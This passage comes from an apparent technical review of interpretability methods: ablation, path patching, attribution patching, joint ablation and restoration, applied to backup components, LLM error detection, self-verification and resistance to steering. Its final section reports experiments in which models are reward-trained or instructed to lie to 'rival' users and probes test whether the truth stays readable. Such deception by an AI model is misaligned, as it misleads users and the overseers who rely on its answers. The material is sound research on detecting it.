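Suppose a toy version of the geography model has three components. An error signal $s$ is 1 after a wrong answer and 0 after a right one. A reader takes the signal as input and adds $r$ to the logit of "Correction". A backup checks the answer for itself, with $m = 1$ if it finds a mismatch and $m = 0$ otherwise, and adds $b$ only when the error signal is missing:

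$$r = 2s, \qquad b = 2m(1 - s), \qquad \text{logit} = r + b .$$

The original prompt has the answer "Sydney" and the counterfactual has "Canberra", for which $s$, $m$ and the logit are all 0.

| Run on "Sydney" | Reader adds | Backup adds | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Signal ablated everywhere | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Signal changed only for the reader | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal changed only for the backup | 2 | 2 | 4 |

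Ordinary ablation of the signal has no effect here. The direct effect is also zero, because the signal affects the logit only through other components. Yet the signal is responsible for the whole logit in the intact run, and patching the route to the reader removes it. Patching the route to the backup raises the logit by the same amount, so the two effects cancel and the total effect is zero.

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) applied the method to prompts where the model must complete a span of years with an end year later than the start year. The counterfactual prompts used a start year ending in 01, so a component that normally promotes later years would promote every year after 01, including many that are too early for the original prompt. The experimenters sent this change only along the path from one MLP to the logits. Later components could not respond to it, so the experimenters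 could attribute the resulting errors to that MLP.

Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, component A may affect the output only through component B, or A may affect it directly while B amplifies or cancels part of A's contribution.

The difficulty is choosing the routes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write out a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and give each route its own copy of the input:

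$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0 .$$

Two layers give four routes, and each further layer doubles the number, so 32 layers would give more than four billion. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore test a hypothesis about which routes matter by giving the counterfactual input to all the others and checking whether the output hardly changes. In a small model that continues repeated sequences, their first hypothesis accounted for 28.2 percent of the effect, and adding more routes raised this to 73.5 percent.

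They caution that this test measures whether the chosen routes are sufficient, not whether the list is complete. If a majority vote of identical components determines the output, any majority of them will reproduce it. In the toy network, an explanation that mentions only the backup and omits the component that was producing the logit would pass the test, because the logit stays at 2 when the error signal takes its counterfactual value.

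A simpler way to block a known backup is to freeze it, which means ablating the signal while holding the backup at its original output and letting everything else respond. But an unknown backup can still compensate. If researchers freeze every later component instead, they also freeze the reader, so the measured effect in the toy network goes back to zero.

### Gradient estimates and cancellation

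Testing every component separately takes a great deal of computation. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a Chinchilla model with 70 billion parameters has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP*. A faster method, attribution patching, estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the output $Y$ with respect to each activation $z$:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (z' - z) \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial z} .$$

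The estimate can miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, so the total is 0.2. If the indirect effect is estimated at −1.98, an error of 10 percent, the estimated total is 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

To reduce this problem, Kramár and colleagues use a method they call GradDrop. They block the gradient through one layer at a time, which is equivalent to freezing that layer's output, then average the absolute values of the estimates across all layers. In the toy network, the slope is 2 through the reader and −2 through the backup, so the ordinary estimate is zero. If the reader and the backup are in different layers, blocking either one leaves an estimate of magnitude 2.

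Kramár and colleagues examined the three most serious misses that GradDrop corrected among one model's neurons. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which is strong evidence of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain it.

Slopes also mislead where the output is locally flat, because a large change may have a large effect even though a tiny one has none. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a variant that addresses this with integrated gradients, which average the slope over points between the two activations. But GradDrop and integrated gradients both start from the intact model, where a backup may not yet contribute to the output.

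### Finding backups by removing something first

Joint ablation removes several components together so that a backup can't replace the lost signal. The number of possible combinations is enormous, so researchers need a way to choose which components to remove. Gong and colleagues start with a primary set $P$ that the researcher supplies, such as the name-mover heads, then look for other components that matter more once $P$ is removed.

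Let $z_0$ be the logits of the intact model, $z_u$ the logits without component $u$, $z_P$ the logits without the primary set, and $z_{P,u}$ the logits without either. The conditional co-ablation score is

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_P - z_{P,u}) - \mathcal{E}(z_0 - z_u) .$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the output as the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability in the intact model and averaged over prompts. Subtracting the second term removes whatever importance the component already had.

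In the toy network, removing the backup alone changes nothing, so the second term is zero. If the error signal has already been removed, removing the backup lowers the logit of "Correction" by 2. If this token had a 40 percent probability and no other logit changes, the variance is $0.4 \times 0.6 \times 2^2 = 0.96$, which is the backup's score.

Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model. Their construction is similar to the toy network. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the output be

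$$q + (1 - q)\,a ,$$

where $a = 1$ is the backup's activity. An irrelevant component also has activity 1 but doesn't appear in the formula. While $q = 1$, removing either component changes nothing, and the slope of the output is zero for both. Any score based only on these measurements must therefore rate them equally. When $q = 0$, removing the backup lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing the irrelevant component still does nothing.

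The score was tested on GPT-2 Small, with the three name movers as the primary set and the other 141 heads as candidates, eight of which were known backups. It reached an AUROC of 0.941, where guessing gives 0.5. GradDrop, the best of the intact-model attribution scores tested, reached 0.665. Importance measured after the removal, without subtracting the earlier importance, reached 0.758.

The result depended on removing the right heads. When Gong and colleagues removed each of the 16 matched sets of heads mentioned earlier instead of the name movers, the average AUC was 0.40, worse than guessing, so general disruption doesn't explain the AUC of 0.941.

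The test is somewhat circular because Wang and colleagues had originally identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of five dormant heads, using only attention patterns, copying ability and direct contributions in the intact model. The score reached 0.983 on this list. It also reached 0.983 on the original list when they held the divisor in every normalisation step at its intact value, so rescaling hadn't created the apparent backups.

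However, the intact model can be used to identify backup heads more accurately than the comparison with 0.665 suggests. Ranking heads by how closely their activity tracked that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it concerns measurements of one component at a time and this ranking compares components with one another. Even with this high AUC, only four of the eight known backups were among the top eight heads.

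Gong and colleagues tested whether the top eight heads contributed to the repair. After removing the name movers, they froze those eight heads at their intact outputs, and the margin fell by a further 0.90 logits. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. Freezing the eight heads that GradDrop ranked highest lowered it by 1.36, even though none of them was a known backup. A large drop therefore shows that the margin depended on those heads changing their outputs after the removal, but doesn't show that they are the known backups.

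They also removed the name movers together with the top eight heads, and compared the result with removing the known backups in place of those eight. The margins differed by 0.99 logits on average, only modestly better than the 1.24 for random heads. The full next-token probability distributions matched considerably more closely than they did for random heads.

Evidence from other settings is weaker still. Across twelve tests covering four groups of heads in GPT-2 Small, the score's rank correlation with the repair each head carried was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.123. In eight other models, removing the heads the score selected along with the primary set always did more damage than removing random heads along with it. But on average across model families, GradDrop's selections did slightly more damage than the score's.

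The main practical limit is that the researcher must already know the primary set. Supplying just one of the three name movers still gave an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set reduced it to 0.74. For the geography model, the primary set would be the error direction and any copies of it. If the researchers missed a copy, a backup might never be triggered, and the method wouldn't find that backup.

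### Restoration patching

In restoration patching, researchers start from a run where the behaviour is absent, insert one activation from a run where it is present, and check whether the behaviour appears. In the geography model, they would run the prompt with "Canberra" and insert the error signal from the "Sydney" run. If the model then wrote "Correction", the signal would be sufficient to produce it in that context. In the toy network, inserting $s = 1$ raises the logit from 0 to 2, although removing the same signal from the "Sydney" run had no effect.

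Restoration is useful in cases of overdetermination, where either of two error representations, such as one at the line break and one at "Sydney", can produce the correction alone. Removing them one at a time misses both, because the one that remains still produces the correction. If both are removed first, restoring either one brings the correction back, so restoration finds both.

The opposite happens when the model needs both marks. Removing either one stops the correction, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that removal finds all the members of a "both" arrangement but not all the members of an "either" arrangement, and that restoration does the reverse. Both methods find contributions that add together. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore combines the two methods, and a study of error detection in the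 next section uses restoration alongside joint ablation.

Restoration can still miss a dormant backup. In the toy network, the backup's output on "Sydney" is 0, so copying it into the "Canberra" run changes nothing. To find the backup by restoration, researchers would have to restore $m$, the mismatch it detects, rather than its output.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the exact relation between the two measurements:

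$$\text{removal effect} = \text{restoration effect} + \text{interaction} .$$

The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. For the toy error signal, the removal effect is 0 and the restoration effect is 2, so the interaction is −2. The result was similar for name-mover head 9.9 in GPT-2 Small. Removing it lowered the margin by 0.294 and restoring it raised the margin by 2.575, so the interaction was −2.281.

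Restoration missed most of nine other heads that the model needs to detect or pass on the information that a name is repeated. Ranking the model's 144 heads by removal put all nine in the top 26, while ranking them by restoration put only one there, in nineteenth place. The counterfactual prompts contained three different names, so the later heads that normally use this information had little of it to use.

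A negative interaction doesn't prove a backup relationship either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative interactions in four backup heads that resemble name movers, but three of the four had almost the same effect with or without the name movers. Another head, 10.2, had an interaction of only −0.07, yet its removal effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were gone. These figures imply a restoration effect of 0.12, which is too small to indicate that increase, so researchers still have to remove groups of components to find backups like this one.

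The choice of counterfactual prompt affects how much the two methods disagree. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, removal and restoration ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. The correlation was 0.15 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Medium, where the counterfactual used three unrelated names.

It also matters where researchers restore activations because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, an activation from a late layer already reflects everything computed before it. Restoring the entire residual stream at the line break just before the output would bring back "Correction" in any model, but it would not show which earlier signal produced it.

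### What each method answers

For the toy network, the methods give different answers because they ask different questions about the error signal:

| Method | Question | Effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ablation | Does the output depend on the signal when everything can respond? | 0 |
| Path patching to the reader | How much did the signal contribute along this route? | −2 |
| Ablating the signal and the backup together | Does the output depend on the signal once the backup has gone? | −2 |
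| Restoring the signal after a right answer | Can the signal produce the output by itself? | +2 |

Path patching and joint ablation give the same result here because the backup adds nothing in the intact run. If it normally added 0.5, path patching would leave that 0.5 in place, while joint ablation would remove it too.

An effect on a frozen path shows how much the signal contributes, but not whether the behaviour depends on it. In the toy network, the signal contributes 2 logits through its route to the reader, but a developer who deleted the signal would see no drop in corrections as long as the backup worked.

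Freezing also puts the model in states that it can't reach by itself. No prompt can make the toy network combine a wrong answer, no error signal and an inactive backup, because the backup always responds when a wrong answer occurs without an error signal. In a real model, later layers may react unpredictably to such a mixture, as they may in resample ablation. Researchers can check for this by patching the same route with the signal from another wrong answer, such as "Melbourne". If the corrections fall just as much, the mixture of values is probably responsible.

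Joint ablation can do general damage, and removing more components doesn't necessarily have a larger effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small with counterfactual values, which lowered the right name's margin over the wrong one by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads known to be involved in the task lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads favoured the right name while the 26 were intact, but favoured the wrong name once those 26 were replaced. Jointly ablating an error signal and a suspected backup could similarly change what unrelated components do.

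Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and known backups together lowered the margin by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their individual effects (0.67). Removing random sets of the same size lowered it by about the sum of their individual effects. General damage is therefore an unlikely explanation for the excess, but this comparison doesn't distinguish a dormant backup from a copy that was active all along.

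### Long generated answers

All these experiments measure predictions at fixed positions in text that the researchers supply. None tests the methods on a long answer the model writes itself, so the difficulties below are inferred from how generation works, not measured.

A language model adds each token it writes to its input, so once the intact and ablated runs produce different tokens, their inputs differ from then on. Suppose the intact geography model writes "Correction: Canberra" after the line break, and the ablated model begins a sentence about Sydney's harbour. A backup head's original value at the tenth token after the line break comes from a sentence that isn't in the ablated run. Freezing the head at that value would insert information about the wrong sentence. Path patching and restoration have the same problem.

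Researchers can avoid the mismatch by supplying the intact model's answer to both runs and comparing the probability of each token. But the ablated model then can't write its own answer, so a lie it would have started in the second sentence and built on in the third never appears.

The model can also recompute the signal at any later token, because the question and answer remain in its input. If researchers ablate the error direction only at the first line break, the model may still detect the mistake two sentences later.

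Suppose the ablation reduces the chance of a correction at the first line break from 40 to 10 percent, and the model has three more opportunities to correct itself, each with a 20 percent chance. If the opportunities are independent, the intact model corrects itself at some point in $1 - 0.6 \times 0.8^3 = 69$ percent of answers, and the ablated model in $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8^3 = 54$ percent. The loss shrinks from 30 percentage points at the line break to 15 over the whole answer, even though no backup component is involved.

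Ablating the direction at every token would block this route, but the damage could accumulate as the model reads its own increasingly unusual text. Researchers could reduce these problems by keeping the ablation in place throughout, ablating random directions in the same way, and recording when each answer first differs from the intact model's. Up to that point, the intact model's activations still match the text, so they can use path patching to look for compensation. After that point, they can still compare how often the two models correct themselves or lie, but they no longer have matching activations to freeze or restore.

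## Tests of internal error signals

Error detection is easier to test when the model gives its verdict in a single token, because the text is then the same with and without the intervention. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* uses this design and applies ablation, joint ablation and restoration to the same signal. Ablating the signal alone gave a null result, but the other two methods showed that this result was misleading.

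### A verdict on the model's own answer

The experimenters put 7,227 trivia questions to Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. In a second prompt, they showed the model each question and the answer it had given, followed by a newline and a request to say whether the answer was correct (Y or N). In a third prompt, they showed it that verdict and asked what it now believed the answer was.

They measured how well the model told its right answers from its wrong ones with a quantity from signal detection theory called d′ ("d prime"):

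$$d' = z(H) - z(F) .$$

$H$ is the share of right answers the model accepts, and $F$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The function $z$ converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 90 percent becomes 1.28. If the geography model accepts 90 percent of its right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones, d′ is 1.28. If it accepts 90 percent of both, d′ is 0, so a model can't get a high score by accepting everything.

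Gemma accepted most of its answers, including 98 percent of the right ones and 68 percent of the wrong ones, and its d′ was 1.67. It accepted wrong answers much less often when it hadn't written them. On a subset of 1,929 questions, it accepted 59 percent of its own wrong answers, 31 percent of plausible wrong answers written by another model, and 2 percent of answers from an unrelated subject. Since the questions were the same each time, the verdict must depend on the answer and not only on how hard the question is.

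A probe trained on layer 30 activity at the newline predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. Among wrong answers alone it reached 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the model's stated confidence combined with the probability it had given to the answer. The newline comes before the request for a verdict, and the model cannot attend to later tokens, so it had computed most of what decides its verdict before it received the request.

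### One null result and two positive ones

The experimenters ran their interventions on 1,000 trials, on which the intact model's d′ was about 1.2. In the ablation experiment, they replaced all the activity at the newline, one layer at a time, with its average over 200 other trials. These included equal numbers of accepted right answers, rejected right answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected wrong answers, so the average didn't favour either verdict. d′ changed by no more than 0.062 at any layer. The standard error of a d′ from 1,000 trials is, by a rough calculation, a little over 0.1, so a change this small could easily be noise.

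Taken alone, this result would suggest that the newline signal is a by-product. The evidence would seem stronger than most because the experimenters removed the whole vector at that position instead of a single direction, so no other direction there could have preserved the information at the ablated layer. They also used a balanced replacement and a fairly large sample.

In the restoration experiment, the researchers damaged the prompt by replacing the embeddings of the answer's tokens (the vectors that enter the first layer) with averages from other trials. The model could no longer tell which answer it was judging, and d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored only the original activity at the newline in layer 30, and d′ rose to 0.89, recovering 74 percent of the loss. The activity at the newline can therefore produce most of the model's ability to detect errors, even though removing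 it had no effect.

Joint ablation helped explain the conflict. Ablating the last token of the answer at layer 27 reduced d′ to 0.82, and ablating the newline as well reduced it to 0.31. That further drop of 0.51 was about eight times the largest change from ablating the newline alone. The next layer gave a similar result, with a d′ of 1.05 after ablating only the answer token and 0.58 after ablating both.

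The experimenters repeated all this with Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers:

| Measurement of d′ | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1.17 | 1.44 |
| Largest change from ablating the newline alone | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Answer token ablated (layer 27 in Gemma, 15 in Qwen) | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Answer token and newline ablated, same layer | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Answer damaged | 0.09 | 0.83 |
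| Answer damaged, newline restored (layer 30 in Gemma, 15 in Qwen) | 0.89 | 1.25 |

The pattern is the same, but Qwen's restoration result is weaker evidence. Damaging the answer left Qwen with a d′ of 0.83, probably because the question alone showed whether it was likely to have answered correctly. There was therefore only 0.61 to recover, and restoration recovered 0.42 of it.

### Copies, recomputation or self-repair

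These results show that the answer token and the newline can substitute for each other in the middle layers. They don't establish self-repair, because the experimenters measured the verdict rather than the contributions of later components, and two simpler explanations fit the results.

One possibility is that the answer token and the newline both already held the information. Ablating Gemma's answer token at layer 22 reduced d′ to −0.21, no better than guessing, although the newline was intact. The newline evidently didn't yet hold enough information to support a verdict. Ablating the answer token at layer 25 left a d′ of 0.44, and by layer 30 it did no harm. Over these layers, the information was apparently moving from the answer to later positions, and for a while both the answer token and the newline held enough of it to support a verdict.

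The results at layer 30 suggest a further copy of the information. Ablating the newline along with the answer token no longer did more damage than ablating the answer token alone, yet restoring the newline helped most at this layer. In the intact model, the information had probably reached the end of the prompt by then. In the damaged run, nothing useful had reached the end of the prompt, but later layers could still retrieve the information from the newline.

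The other explanation is recomputation: the experimenters ablated one layer at a time, so later layers could have attended to the answer token again and rebuilt the newline's contents. This seems especially likely for ablations in early layers, before the information had moved to the newline. Ablating the newline at every layer at once would prevent recomputation, and training a new probe on the newline after a single-layer ablation would show whether the signal had returned.

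It is also unclear what the newline holds. The experimenters consider it a cleaner place to study the evaluation than the answer token, which also holds the answer, but attention could have copied the answer to the newline too. Later layers would then receive the answer when the whole vector was restored, and could compute an evaluation from it. The probe's accuracy makes it likely that the newline holds an evaluation, but none of the interventions isolated the probe's direction.

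Swapping activity between questions could show whether later layers use an evaluation stored at the newline or only the name of the answer. Researchers could damage the answer to a question about Canada's capital and insert the newline activity from "capital of Australia: Canberra". The model should then accept the answer if later layers use the inserted evaluation, which is favourable, and reject it if they use only the name, because Canberra is not the capital of Canada.

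The interventions also tested only the verdict, not the correction that followed it. The two are closely related in Gemma, which changed 97 percent of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27 percent of those it had accepted. But the third prompt included the verdict, so the model may have changed its answer because it saw the "N", regardless of how much of the newline signal remained. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right only about a third of the time. A newline probe predicted modestly well which changes would succeed (AUROC 0.614), but no intervention tested whether the model uses that information.

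### Positions where the signal seems unused

Probes could also predict the verdict from tokens after the newline, inside the request for a verdict. The experimenters intervened on two of these tokens, the first and ninth after the newline. Ablating either one changed d′ by less than 0.03 at every layer, and restoring either one in the damaged prompt didn't raise d′ at any layer.

These positions are good candidates for a true negative. If either held a spare copy that later layers could use, restoration should have detected it, as it did at the newline, and ablation should have detected anything indispensable that either supplied. The measurements were sensitive enough, since the same procedures detected large effects at other positions in the same prompts.

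Both tests could miss a more complicated arrangement. Suppose a later component needs the signal from any two of three positions. Removing one position leaves two, and restoring only one provides too few, so neither test would show an effect. Researchers would have to ablate or restore these tokens in combination to rule this out. Until someone does, the simplest explanation is that attention carried the verdict information to these tokens and nothing later depended on it.

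### Verification in written reasoning

Reasoning models check their work without being asked, unlike the model in the trivia experiment, which was prompted for a verdict. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle called Countdown. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, for example, the model tries combinations until it finds 40 × 14 / 20. It marks every attempt as "this works" or "not 28", so the experimenters knew exactly where each check took place.

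The first step was to find MLP neurons whose outputs point in the direction that a probe associates with success. Setting 50 of these neurons per layer to zero reduced the probability of "this" after a correct solution from 0.98 to 0.70, or to 0.54 according to a figure caption. At either value, "this" remained the most likely token, so the model would still have marked the solution as correct.

The ablation had a large effect, but a count of verdicts would show no change. Taking the smaller drop, the log-odds of "this" fell from about 3.9 to 0.8, a loss of more than three quarters. The neurons contribute a great deal to the verdict, but the log-odds stayed above zero without them, so the verdict was the same.

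Part of what remained came from neurons associated with failure, and the ablation worked better when Lee and colleagues removed those too. They explain this by the model's activation function, which gives an inactive neuron a small negative value instead of zero. A negative amount of a "failure" vector points toward success, so inactive failure neurons were helping to confirm correct solutions. They were already doing this before the ablation, so they were not acting as backups.

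Switching off attention heads had a larger effect. The model can check an attempt by comparing its result with the target number in the prompt, and 33 of the 576 heads attended strongly to that number when the model had found a solution. Switching off all 33, or only three of them, all in layer 17, made the model reject correct solutions almost every time. As controls, the experimenters switched off random sets of 33 or three heads.

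The experimenters took 300 puzzles that the model had solved and confirmed before the ablation, and counted how often it now failed to confirm a correct solution. The model would fail this test if the ablation had removed its ability to compare numbers, but also if the ablation had only made it more likely to write "not". Comparing its verdicts on right and wrong attempts, as d′ does, would separate these effects. Ablating other small sets of heads also disabled verification, so Lee and colleagues describe the three heads as a critical component of a larger mechanism.

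The outcome was different in a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model. With the corresponding heads switched off, it usually marked a correct solution as wrong, then wrote that the solution worked after all. Lee and colleagues think this suggests a larger verification circuit. But they describe switching off the heads only when the model was about to mark an attempt. If so, the heads were working again when the model reconsidered, and it could have recovered by repeating the check with the same heads, without any backup.

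Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, studied simpler checks in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The models judged short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The researchers found "consistency heads", which attend strongly from a digit of the final answer to the same digit of the calculated result when the two match. These heads can detect that 16 and 13 differ, but not that 5 + 8 = 16 is wrong if the final answer is also 16. The models did poorly when both numbers were wrong in the same way. In these cases, Qwen 2.5 1.5B correctly judged both the faulty solution and its correct version in only 12 percent of pairs, compared with about 60 percent when the two numbers disagreed.

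To test the consistency heads, Bertolazzi and colleagues took their attention patterns from a prompt with mismatched numbers and inserted them into a prompt with a consistent error. Detection improved substantially. As a control, they also inserted patterns into random heads. The experiment shows that consistency heads can influence the verdict, but it isn't an ablation and doesn't show that error detection depends on them. They also multiplied the inserted patterns by 3.1 to 3.4, so attention weights that always sum to one in ordinary use summed to more than three.

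The same study suggests why a model might not use a signal that a probe can read. All four models could calculate the sums perfectly, but in most, a probe could read the correct result only in the upper layers, after the middle layers had compared the digits. The exception was Phi-3-Mini, where a probe could partly read the result in the middle layers. Phi-3-Mini was also the best at detecting consistent errors, at 41 percent.

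When the experimenters copied activity from layer 22 of Qwen 2.5 1.5B back into layer 1, accuracy on consistent errors rose by about 81 percentage points. The earlier layers could apparently use the correct sum when they received it in time. Ablating the sum in the upper layers might therefore leave the verdict unchanged because the model has already made the comparison. The null result would then correctly show that the verdict doesn't depend on the sum in those layers.

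### Resistance to steering

Models can also correct themselves over longer stretches of text, and an ablation may reduce this behaviour without ending it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this in Llama 3.3 70B in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked the model to explain everyday tasks while steering it toward an unrelated subject by adding a vector for that subject to the residual stream at every token it wrote. In one example, they asked how to calculate probability and steered toward body positions. The model wrote about standing and sitting, said it had made a mistake, and started again with a mostly relevant explanation.

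Another model divided each response into attempts, counting a new one only when the text explicitly started over, and scored each attempt for relevance. Of Llama's 4,877 steered responses, 7.4 percent started over and 3.8 percent both started over and improved. Without steering, none of the tested models started over in 7,892 responses.

To find features involved in this behaviour, McKenzie and colleagues paired the model's ordinary responses with either the right prompt or a random one, and looked for sparse autoencoder features that differed between the two. They selected 26 and set them to zero during steering:

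| Condition | Started over | Started over and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected features set to zero | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features set to zero, average of three sets | 7.9% | 4.2% |

General damage is an unlikely explanation for the decrease, because the random features matched the selected ones in how often and how strongly they were active, and the relevance of the first attempt hardly changed. The size of the effect is less certain. If the trials are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the fall from 3.8 to 2.8 percent is roughly 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points.

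McKenzie and colleagues also tested 20 new prompts, because they had used the original ones to choose the features. The paper's summary gives a reduction of 30 to 45 percent on the new prompts, but its table shows successful corrections falling from 5.0 to 3.8 percent of responses when all 26 features were turned off, a reduction of 24 percent. With about 240 responses per condition, that is a drop from 12 responses to 9, which is too small to confirm the effect on successful corrections.

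About three quarters of the restarts remained after the ablation on the original prompts. One explanation is that the search missed features. It compared relevant with irrelevant responses, so it would find features that differ between them whether or not they help start a correction. It could also overlook features that become active only during steering, and features in other layers, because it used an autoencoder for a single layer. Many of the 26 features it found were no more active in irrelevant text than in relevant text, and some were less active, so they are not all detectors of irrelevant text.

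A second explanation is that other components compensated for the removal of the 26 features. McKenzie and colleagues distinguish the model's resistance from the hydra effect, because the model recovers openly in its text while the steering continues. That distinction concerns the response to steering, so a hydra effect could still have followed the removal of the features. They didn't measure whether any later component responded to the removal.

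The third explanation, that the model restarts because it can read its own irrelevant text, has more direct support. McKenzie and colleagues gave the model the openings of steered, off-topic responses and had it continue them without steering. It started over in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95 percent of those restarts improved the response. Under steering, on the same source prompts, it started over in only 2 to 3 percent of cases and improved about half the time. The comparison isn't exact, because they chose responses that had stayed off topic long enough to provide an opening. Even so, the text alone was enough to trigger restarts.

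An ablation that weakens detection at each token may still leave many restarts, because the model has repeated chances to notice the problem, as it does when correcting a wrong answer. The ablation may also have missed some features, since the 26 may be only part of what the model uses to recognise that its text is off topic. Repeating the ablation on the unsteered continuations would help show what the features respond to. If restarts fell by about a quarter there too, the features probably help the model respond to the text. If restarts didn't fall, the features would more likely belong to a separate response to the steering itself, and the text could account for many of the remaining restarts.

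## Tests of honesty, deception and reward-hacking representations

When a model is honest, the true answer and the answer it is about to give are the same, so a direction found in honest text could encode either. Ablating that direction may remove something other than the model's knowledge of the truth. Tests of error detection can avoid this problem more easily. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game that separates the two answers.

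### Truth and the expected answer

In each round, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. It replies with a letter, and each prompt redefines which letter means 0 and which means 1.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for lying to rivals in the game until it did so in every test round. A probe trained on ally rounds to read the bit from the final layer then averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival rounds across three training runs, which means it ranked almost every pair of rounds with different bits in the wrong order. A researcher might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

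But nothing in the ally rounds could teach the probe whether to follow the truth or the expected answer, because the two are always the same there. With rivals, the expected answer is the opposite of the truth, so for any probe

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{expected answer}} = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} .$$

The probe that scored 0.006 for the truth therefore scored 0.994 for the expected answer. The truth was clearly still readable from the same activations. A second probe, trained on ally and rival rounds together, read the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000. It also had about twice as many training examples, so the gain may not come entirely from separating the two labels.

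Checking a probe on more honest examples doesn't catch this mistake. Jayabahu trained two probes on Llama-3.1-8B's ally rounds, using two wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. Under one of those wordings, both probes were right on every new ally round, so a researcher checking only those rounds could have chosen either as the "truth direction". But their AUROCs on the same set of rival rounds were 0.080 and 0.986.

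The choice of rounds used to compute a direction affects how much signal ablation removes. At the final layer of four reward-trained models, the directions from ally rounds and mixed rounds had a cosine $c$ between 0.53 and 0.59. Ablating one direction leaves $1 - c^2$, or 65 to 72 percent, of any signal along the other.

### An ablation that left the truth readable

Jayabahu also tried to remove the bit from the Gemma model, using iterative nullspace projection to take out one, two, four or eight directions at a single layer. A new probe, trained on the ablated activations each time, gave these AUROCs, with any value below 0.5 replaced by one minus that value:

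| Directions removed | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.939 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.913 | 0.591 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.608 |

The model still told allies the truth in at least 99.8 percent of 1,000 rounds, whichever directions were removed. But the bit remained almost perfectly readable at layer 24, so the first premise of the null-result argument failed, and the result doesn't show that the model could do without the bit at these layers. Jayabahu calls the result "uninterpretable rather than negative".

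Layer 32 comes closer to a real test. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 0.58 there by chance, so removing two or more directions left little that a linear probe could read. A linear reader could not get the right answer in every round from a signal that faint alone. The model may have used a nonlinear encoding, or worked out its answer before layer 32. The bit was also still in the system prompt, and later attention heads may have read it again. Jayabahu's measurements don't distinguish these possibilities from self-repair.

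As a positive control, Jayabahu replaced all the activity at the answer position in a rival round with activity from an ally round. The model's answer changed in all or nearly all rounds, so something at that position evidently affects the answer. The swap changes the information about who the user is and which answer the model is about to give, as well as any record of the truth, so it doesn't show which of these mattered.

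The failed removal also limits what researchers can learn by comparing models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-trained probe scored 0.000 after reward training but at least 0.985 when the model was simply told to deceive. This gap doesn't show that training hides the truth and instructions don't, because the instructed model lied in only 73.5 percent of rival rounds, and the gap disappeared when Jayabahu compared trained and instructed versions of other models that lied equally reliably. Ablating the truth direction changed neither version's answers, but since the bit survived the ablation, this result is weak evidence about whether the two versions use the truth in the same way.

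### Truth features in a model told to deceive

The study by Tiwari and colleagues differs from Jayabahu's because its ablations did change behaviour. As an earlier section explained, removing features that mattered to both a truth probe and the model's true-or-false answer changed far more answers than removing features that mattered only to the probe. They also removed the probe's whole direction at layer 20 and compared it with sets of 16 features:

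| Removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features shared by the probe and the output | 12.1% |
| 16 features that align best with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

Removing the best-aligned features took away 13.9 percent of the length of the residual stream vector on average, compared with 5.7 percent for the shared features. The weak effect of the best-aligned features therefore isn't due to a smaller intervention.

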